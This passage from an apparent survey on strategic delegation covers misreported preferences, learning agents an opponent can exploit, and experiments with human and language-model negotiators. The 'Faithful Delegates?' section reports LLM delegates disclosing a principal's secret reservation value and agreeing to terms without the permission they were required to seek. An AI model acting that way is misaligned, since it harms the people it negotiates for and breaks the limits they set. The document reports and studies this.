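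In another example, each player shows one side of a coin, and the first player wins when the sides match. A match on heads is worth 2 to her and a match on tails 1, while a mismatch loses her 1. With honest reports she averages 1/5. If she tells her agent that a match on heads is worth only 1, the other agent shows heads half the time instead of 40%, and she averages 1/3. The second owner can also gain by misreporting. But when both reports are best responses to each other, the owners average exactly what they would have with honest reports.

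All these results concern the long run, in games where the average of no-regret play settles at a known equilibrium.

### Learning rules that an opponent can exploit

The owner's choice of learning rule can matter as much as her choice of v. Lin and Chen consider an opponent who knows how the agent learns and can change her strategy over time. They call this opponent the principal, but she is not the agent's owner. They compare her average payoff with the Stackelberg payoff, the most she could get by announcing a strategy to an exact maximiser.

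This example is adapted from theirs. In each round, a coin toss determines whether the state is A or B. The opponent sees the state and sends the agent message 1 or 2. The agent then chooses L, M or R.

| Agent's action | His payoff in A | His payoff in B | Opponent's payoff in A | Opponent's payoff in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| M | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

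The opponent wants the agent to choose R in state B. If the agent understood her messages, he would never choose R when B was more likely than A, because M would be better. When B is no more likely than A, R is worth at most 0 to her, so her Stackelberg payoff is 0.

Suppose that, for each message, the agent keeps a running total of what each action would have earned, and chooses the action with the highest total. Many common learning rules behave roughly like this. For the first 500 of 1,000 rounds, the opponent sends message 1 in state A and message 2 in state B. By the end of those rounds, the agent's totals for message 1 are about 25 for L, −250 for M and 0 for R.

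The opponent then swaps the messages. Message 1 now means B, so L loses 1 each time, and its total falls to 0 after about 25 of these messages. M would be the right choice, but its total is still far below 0, so the agent chooses R for the other 225 or so, and the opponent gets 2 each time. After message 2, the agent keeps choosing M because of its good record, and the opponent loses nothing by this. She averages about 0.45 per round, which approaches 0.5 as the agent's small gain from L shrinks.

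The agent has almost no regret, because no fixed response to each message would have earned him more over the 1,000 rounds. But each time he chose R after message 1, he would have gained 1 by choosing M instead. A *no-swap-regret* rule eliminates this kind of loss too, so in the long run the agent couldn't have gained by replacing every use of one action with another.

Lin and Chen prove that an opponent can't do much better than her Stackelberg payoff against a no-swap-regret agent who has no private information. Her extra average payoff is at most proportional to the agent's average swap regret, which shrinks towards zero. This holds even if she knows his learning rule and changes her strategy every round.

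She can also get close to her Stackelberg payoff against any no-regret agent by using a fixed strategy, but the shortfall can be proportional to the square root of his average regret. If his average regret is 0.01, she could lose around 0.1. A tenth of the time, the agent might make a mistake that lowers his payoff by 0.1, and each such mistake could lower hers by much more.

This protects the agent's owner only partly. The opponent's Stackelberg payoff may come at the owner's expense, as it did for firm 2 in the duopoly. Lin and Chen also report earlier findings that an opponent can sometimes do much better than that payoff, even against a no-swap-regret rule, when the agent has private information, as a bidder in an auction usually does.

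## What have experiments with human and AI delegates found?

An experiment can test whether a principal gains from an agent with different preferences only if principals can change their agents' preferences and other players can respond. Few experiments meet both conditions. Many vary only whether a player uses an agent, which can change the outcome even when the agent and principal have the same preferences.

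### Hiring a delegate in the ultimatum game

In Fershtman and Gneezy's ultimatum game, either side might use a delegate, and the other side could sometimes see how the delegate was paid. In theory, a proposer gains nothing from a delegate, because he moves first and can already make the lowest offer the responder will accept without committing to anything beforehand. A responder whose delegate's pay is visible should get almost the whole sum, like the principal whose agent rejected anything below 9.

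Proposers nevertheless got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether they had to use one or could choose. Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, mention that this may be because responders are less inclined to punish a greedy proposer if the punishment also hurts his delegate. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, cite two related findings. Bartling and Fischbacher (2011) showed that people can avoid punishment for an unfair offer by shifting the blame to a delegate, and Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) reported that principals use delegates to make unfair decisions without feeling responsible for them. A delegate with the principal's own preferences could produce all these effects, so they aren't evidence for strategic delegation.

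Potters and Yang note that responders could also benefit from a delegate, but those with hidden contracts got less. The standard theory doesn't easily explain this loss, because a responder who already expects the minimum offer can't lose by sending a delegate. Real proposers usually offer more than the minimum, partly because people reject insulting offers. The proposers seem to have expected a delegate to be less easily insulted.

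### Paying managers a sales bonus

Huck and colleagues tested whether owners choose the sales bonus that Vickers, Fershtman and Judd, and Sklivas predicted. Seventy-two students in Berlin played owners and managers, in pairs that stayed together for 15 simulated years. The market was the earlier duopoly with every output and bonus multiplied by five. Each firm earned a margin of 60 − q₁ − q₂ per unit, where q₁ and q₂ are the two firms' outputs, so two managers who maximise profit would produce 20 units each. In equilibrium, both owners pay a bonus of 12 per unit and each firm's output rises to 24 units.

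Each year, every owner chose a contract with or without that bonus. After everyone saw both firms' contracts, the managers chose to produce 16, 20, 24 or 28 units. Some firms kept the same rival throughout. Others got a new rival every year, and their managers chose output either once or four times a year.

| | In theory | Same rival | New rival yearly, four choices | New rival yearly, one choice |
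|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' choices that included the bonus | 100% | 18% | 16% | 27% |
| Output of a manager with the only bonus | 28 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.3 |
| Output of his rival without a bonus | 16 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 20.6 |

In theory, an owner who offers the only bonus raises her profit from 400 to 448. In the experiment, among firms that kept the same rival, she averaged 293, while firms in markets without bonuses made about 420, judging by their output. The bonus failed because the other manager raised his output from about 19 units to 23 instead of cutting it. An owner who could count on that response would want a less aggressive manager, because whether a more or less aggressive manager is better depends on how the rival reacts.

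Cooperation between owners only partly explains why they usually left out the bonus. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments that Huck and colleagues use for comparison, people cooperated 22% of the time with changing partners and 52% with fixed ones, and cooperation usually fades with repetition. In Huck and colleagues' own experiment, owners left out the bonus more than 66% of the time at every stage. When owners met a new rival each year and managers chose output four times, no owner offered a bonus in the last five years. Owners earned more without the bonus, given how the managers behaved.

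Huck and colleagues suggest that managers dislike earning less than their rivals. If so, the contracts set the managers' pay, which was only part of what they cared about, and an owner who assumed that her rival's manager wanted only money would have designed the wrong contract. Huck and colleagues add that the theory might work better where firms have different costs, because some inequality is then unavoidable. The experiment offered only one size of bonus, so it doesn't show whether a smaller one would have been profitable.

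### Choosing how much an agent cares about the rival

Potters and Yang gave principals a much finer choice. They recruited 180 people in the Netherlands and paid each agent according to

w × (his principal's payoff) + (1 − w) × (the other principal's payoff),

where his principal chose w between 0 and 2. At w = 1 the agent is aligned. Above 1 he earns more by hurting the other principal, and below 1 he earns more by helping her. All four players in a game saw both weights before the agents acted, and each weight stayed in force for three rounds.

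One version of the game had strategic substitutes, as when firms choose quantities. The other had strategic complements, as when firms choose prices.

| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium weight | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Average weight chosen | 1.38 | 1.19 |
| Share of weights above 1 | 74% | 60% |
| Principal's payoff with two aligned agents, in theory | 73.5 | 44.4 |
| Principal's payoff in equilibrium | 67.2 | 67.2 |
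| Principal's actual payoff | 64.5 | 44.6 |

With substitutes, principals chose aggressive agents and earned less than they would in theory have earned with two aligned agents, much as in the owners' prisoner's dilemma. But the close match between 1.38 and 1.4 is partly luck. The most common choice was 2, the maximum, and the average ranged from 1.14 to 1.52 across five sessions. Potters and Yang calculate an equilibrium weight of only 1.16 given how agents actually responded. Some principals may simply have liked the idea of an agent who beats the other side.

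The prediction failed with complements. Principals were predicted to pay their agents to help each other, which would have earned both principals about 50% more, but they mostly paid them to compete. Potters and Yang attribute this to agents cooperating more than their pay gave them reason to, which left principals with less need to reward cooperation. Given how these agents behaved, the calculated equilibrium weight is 1.10, which is slightly competitive.

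In the substitutes game, unlike in Huck and colleagues' market, aggressive agents were popular. Potters and Yang found that agents in the weaker position fought back here too, but not enough to make an aggressive agent clearly unprofitable. They also cite a duopoly experiment by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues (2016), in which principals made their agents more aggressive by cutting the agents' pay when competitors' profits rose.

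### An AI adviser, coach or delegate

Experiments with AI delegates often keep the agent's goal fixed and vary something else, such as how much control the user gives up. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) recruited 243 people online to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player put a different private value on each colour. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap and the other two accepted or declined.

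Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate moved for the player, who had no veto. Players decided on each turn whether to use the help, and the other players couldn't tell if they had.

Zhu and colleagues compare the results with those of 72 groups from an earlier study. Those groups had no AI and achieved 53.7% of the largest possible gains from trade. Access to the delegate raised that share by an estimated 8.4 percentage points, the coach by 2.6 and the adviser by 0.6. Only the delegate's gain is statistically significant before correcting for the three comparisons (p = 0.033), and it is not significant after the correction (p = 0.10).

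The estimated gain per person was 2.8 points, or 4.3 after an adjustment for people who never let the delegate propose a trade. These figures add little to the case for the delegate because both are calculated from the group's gain of 8.4 points. The first is a third of that gain, and the second is 2.8 divided by the share of people who used the delegate. The comparison is also weak because the study randomized the order in which people got the three kinds of help, but not who played without AI. And a gain of 8.4 points would put these groups at about 62%, above the 59.5% that the model reached in simulations where it played all three roles.

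People who didn't use the delegate for any proposals still seemed to benefit from it. They gained 21.6% more than the average person in the groups without AI, and slightly more than the delegate's users, though this result isn't significant after correction either (p = 0.16). The delegate may have proposed better trades, which benefited everyone, or good bargainers may have preferred to play for themselves. The games with an adviser at least partly support the second explanation, because they had almost as many accepted AI-assisted trades, of similar value, but people who didn't use the adviser saw no such benefit. Zhu and colleagues accept that self-selection probably accounts for some of the effect.

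Of the participants, 44% said they would choose the adviser next time, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% no help. Many valued being able to overrule the model. Participants changed 29% of the offers they requested from the adviser, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only about 30% changed their own offer after hearing from the coach. Participants didn't know that the model tended to trade better than people, and its replies took about 10 seconds of a 60-second turn, which left less time to think about its advice.

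In this experiment, the delegate had the same goal as the player, and nobody could see who had delegated. Any gain therefore came from the model's skill, not from commitment.

### Giving an AI negotiator a different patience

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) comes closer to testing a v that differs from u. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knows whether demand for a product will be high or low, but the seller doesn't. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Each side has a *discount factor*, δ, which measures patience. A profit agreed in round t is worth δᵗ⁻¹ times as much as the same profit in round 1. Both sides know both discount factors.

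Liang and Xu compare the results with the game's *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side plays a best response and draws correct inferences from the other's offers. In equilibrium, the sides agree after 1.25 rounds on average. The models took 2.98 rounds, but they reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available profit, before counting the cost of delay. The weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

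The models also divided the profit more evenly than in equilibrium. A buyer with a discount factor (δ) of 0.4 facing a seller with 0.9 would get about 13% in equilibrium, but got 40%. With the discount factors reversed, she would get about 91%, but got 71%. As in the experiments with human managers, the weaker side held out for more than its equilibrium share.

Liang and Xu test utility design in a further set of comparisons. They suppose that delay costs the principal a fixed amount, and vary the patience specified in the agent's instructions while keeping the opponent's δ at 0.9. In standard bargaining theory the more patient side gets the better deal, so a principal might gain from an agent who is more patient than she is. The table shows which setting earned the principal the most, on average, for each of the nine models.

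| Best setting for the agent | Buyer, true δ of 0.9 | Buyer, true δ of 0.7 | Seller, true δ of 0.9 | Seller, true δ of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More patient than the principal | not tested | 3 models | not tested | 7 models |
| Same as the principal | 4 models | 4 models | 9 models | 2 models |
| Less patient than the principal | 5 models | 2 models | 0 models | 0 models |

Sellers generally did best with the most patient agent available, whatever their own patience, as the theory suggests. When the seller's true δ was 0.7, seven of the nine models did better with an agent set to 0.9. Sellers with a true δ of 0.9 did best with aligned agents, but 0.9 was the highest setting tested, so it is unknown whether an even more patient agent would have done better.

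The buyers' results fit the theory less well. With five of the models, buyers with a true δ of 0.9 did better when they understated their patience. The gain with GPT-4o-mini was 278, compared with an average total profit of about 1,560 to be shared. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini accepted a loss-making contract in about a third of its negotiations as a buyer. The changed instruction, like the distortions that help an agent who chooses by sampling, may therefore have helped by reducing the model's mistakes rather than by influencing the seller.

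The design can't separate these explanations, because the opponent always learned the agent's assigned patience. Hiding it would show how much of the gain depends on the opponent's response. Liang and Xu also changed only one side's patience at a time, so their results don't show what happens when both principals choose.

### When instructions vary or fail

Even when both sides use the same model, the outcome can depend on who writes the instructions. Liang and Xu describe an experiment in which Imas and colleagues (2025) kept the model fixed and let different people write its prompts. Negotiation results varied substantially with the person, and delegation amplified some differences between people. Prompting strategy also had a major influence on results in a competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues (2026), with 286 participants and 182,812 negotiations. A prompt reflects both what its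 writer wants and how well she can express it, so neither result shows which assigned utility works best.

A model may also fail to follow the prompt. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. The agent knows its principal's *reservation value*, the worst terms she would accept, and must keep it secret. It must also ask her permission before agreeing to certain terms or sharing certain documents. A programmed opponent responds to what the agent offers and reveals.

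Liu first used a simple rule-based agent to estimate how much an agent loses by revealing its reservation value. The agent normally captured 70% of the available gain beyond that value, but it captured none when Liu added one sentence disclosing the value and changed nothing else. This follows directly from the opponent's program, which offers exactly the disclosed value and never improves on it. Liu notes that today's language models often fail to exploit such information, so the loss would probably be smaller against them.

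Liu then tested 17 openly available models, with their extended reasoning turned off or set low. Depending on the model, they disclosed the reservation value in 2% to 80% of negotiations, and reached the right outcome without breaking a rule about loyalty, authority or confidentiality in 6% to 75%. Across all models, 48% of agreements broke at least one of these rules. Liu tried extra prompting and a check written in code on one model, and neither helped much.

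Secrecy helps here because the limit is the principal's true one. But the homeowner who told her broker to refuse anything below 300,000 might want the buyer to know that limit. Liu's benchmark counts any disclosure of the limit as a breach, so it doesn't test whether a principal could gain by giving the agent a tougher limit and making it public.

### Which predictions have been tested

The prediction that principals choose aggressive agents when actions are strategic substitutes has the most direct support, although the owners in Huck and colleagues' experiment did not choose them. Potters and Yang also describe two studies of real companies. Kedia (2006) found that executives' pay depends less on profit and more on sales when firms' actions are substitutes than when they are complements. Bloomfield (2018) found that, in industries where firms compete on quantity, revenue-based pay is more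 common when there are fewer large competitors. This pattern appeared only after a rule required companies to disclose executive pay, which fits the theory that a contract must be visible to work as a commitment. But pay can affect how firms compete, and how firms compete can affect pay, so such studies can't easily establish the cause.

The prediction for strategic complements has much weaker support. It failed in Potters and Yang's laboratory experiment, and Bloomfield lacked reliable data to test it in price-setting industries.

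These experiments leave several other assumptions untested. Neither Huck and colleagues nor Potters and Yang compared visible contracts with hidden ones, though Potters and Yang list that comparison as a next step. In both experiments, the agent's pay cost the principal nothing, and a principal couldn't change the contract after seeing the rival's move. Sourbut and colleagues varied the agents' alignment in random games, but they calculated the play and didn't study how people choose agents. Among the AI studies, only Liang and Xu's varied an assigned preference and compared the results using the principal's own preference, but the researchers chose the settings themselves.

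Liang and Xu predict that some patterns will carry over to similar settings. Models should still capture most of the available profit but take longer than they need to, different companies' models should still divide it differently, and loss-making contracts should still come mostly from weaker models. They say the percentages need checking whenever a company updates its models. The percentages also depend on the set-up. When GPT-5-mini negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51% once the models could exchange only numbers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 54% as a buyer against itself and 67% against the leading models from OpenAI and Alibaba, so even a careful test of an agent against its own copy could mislead a principal about how it would do against another principal's agent.
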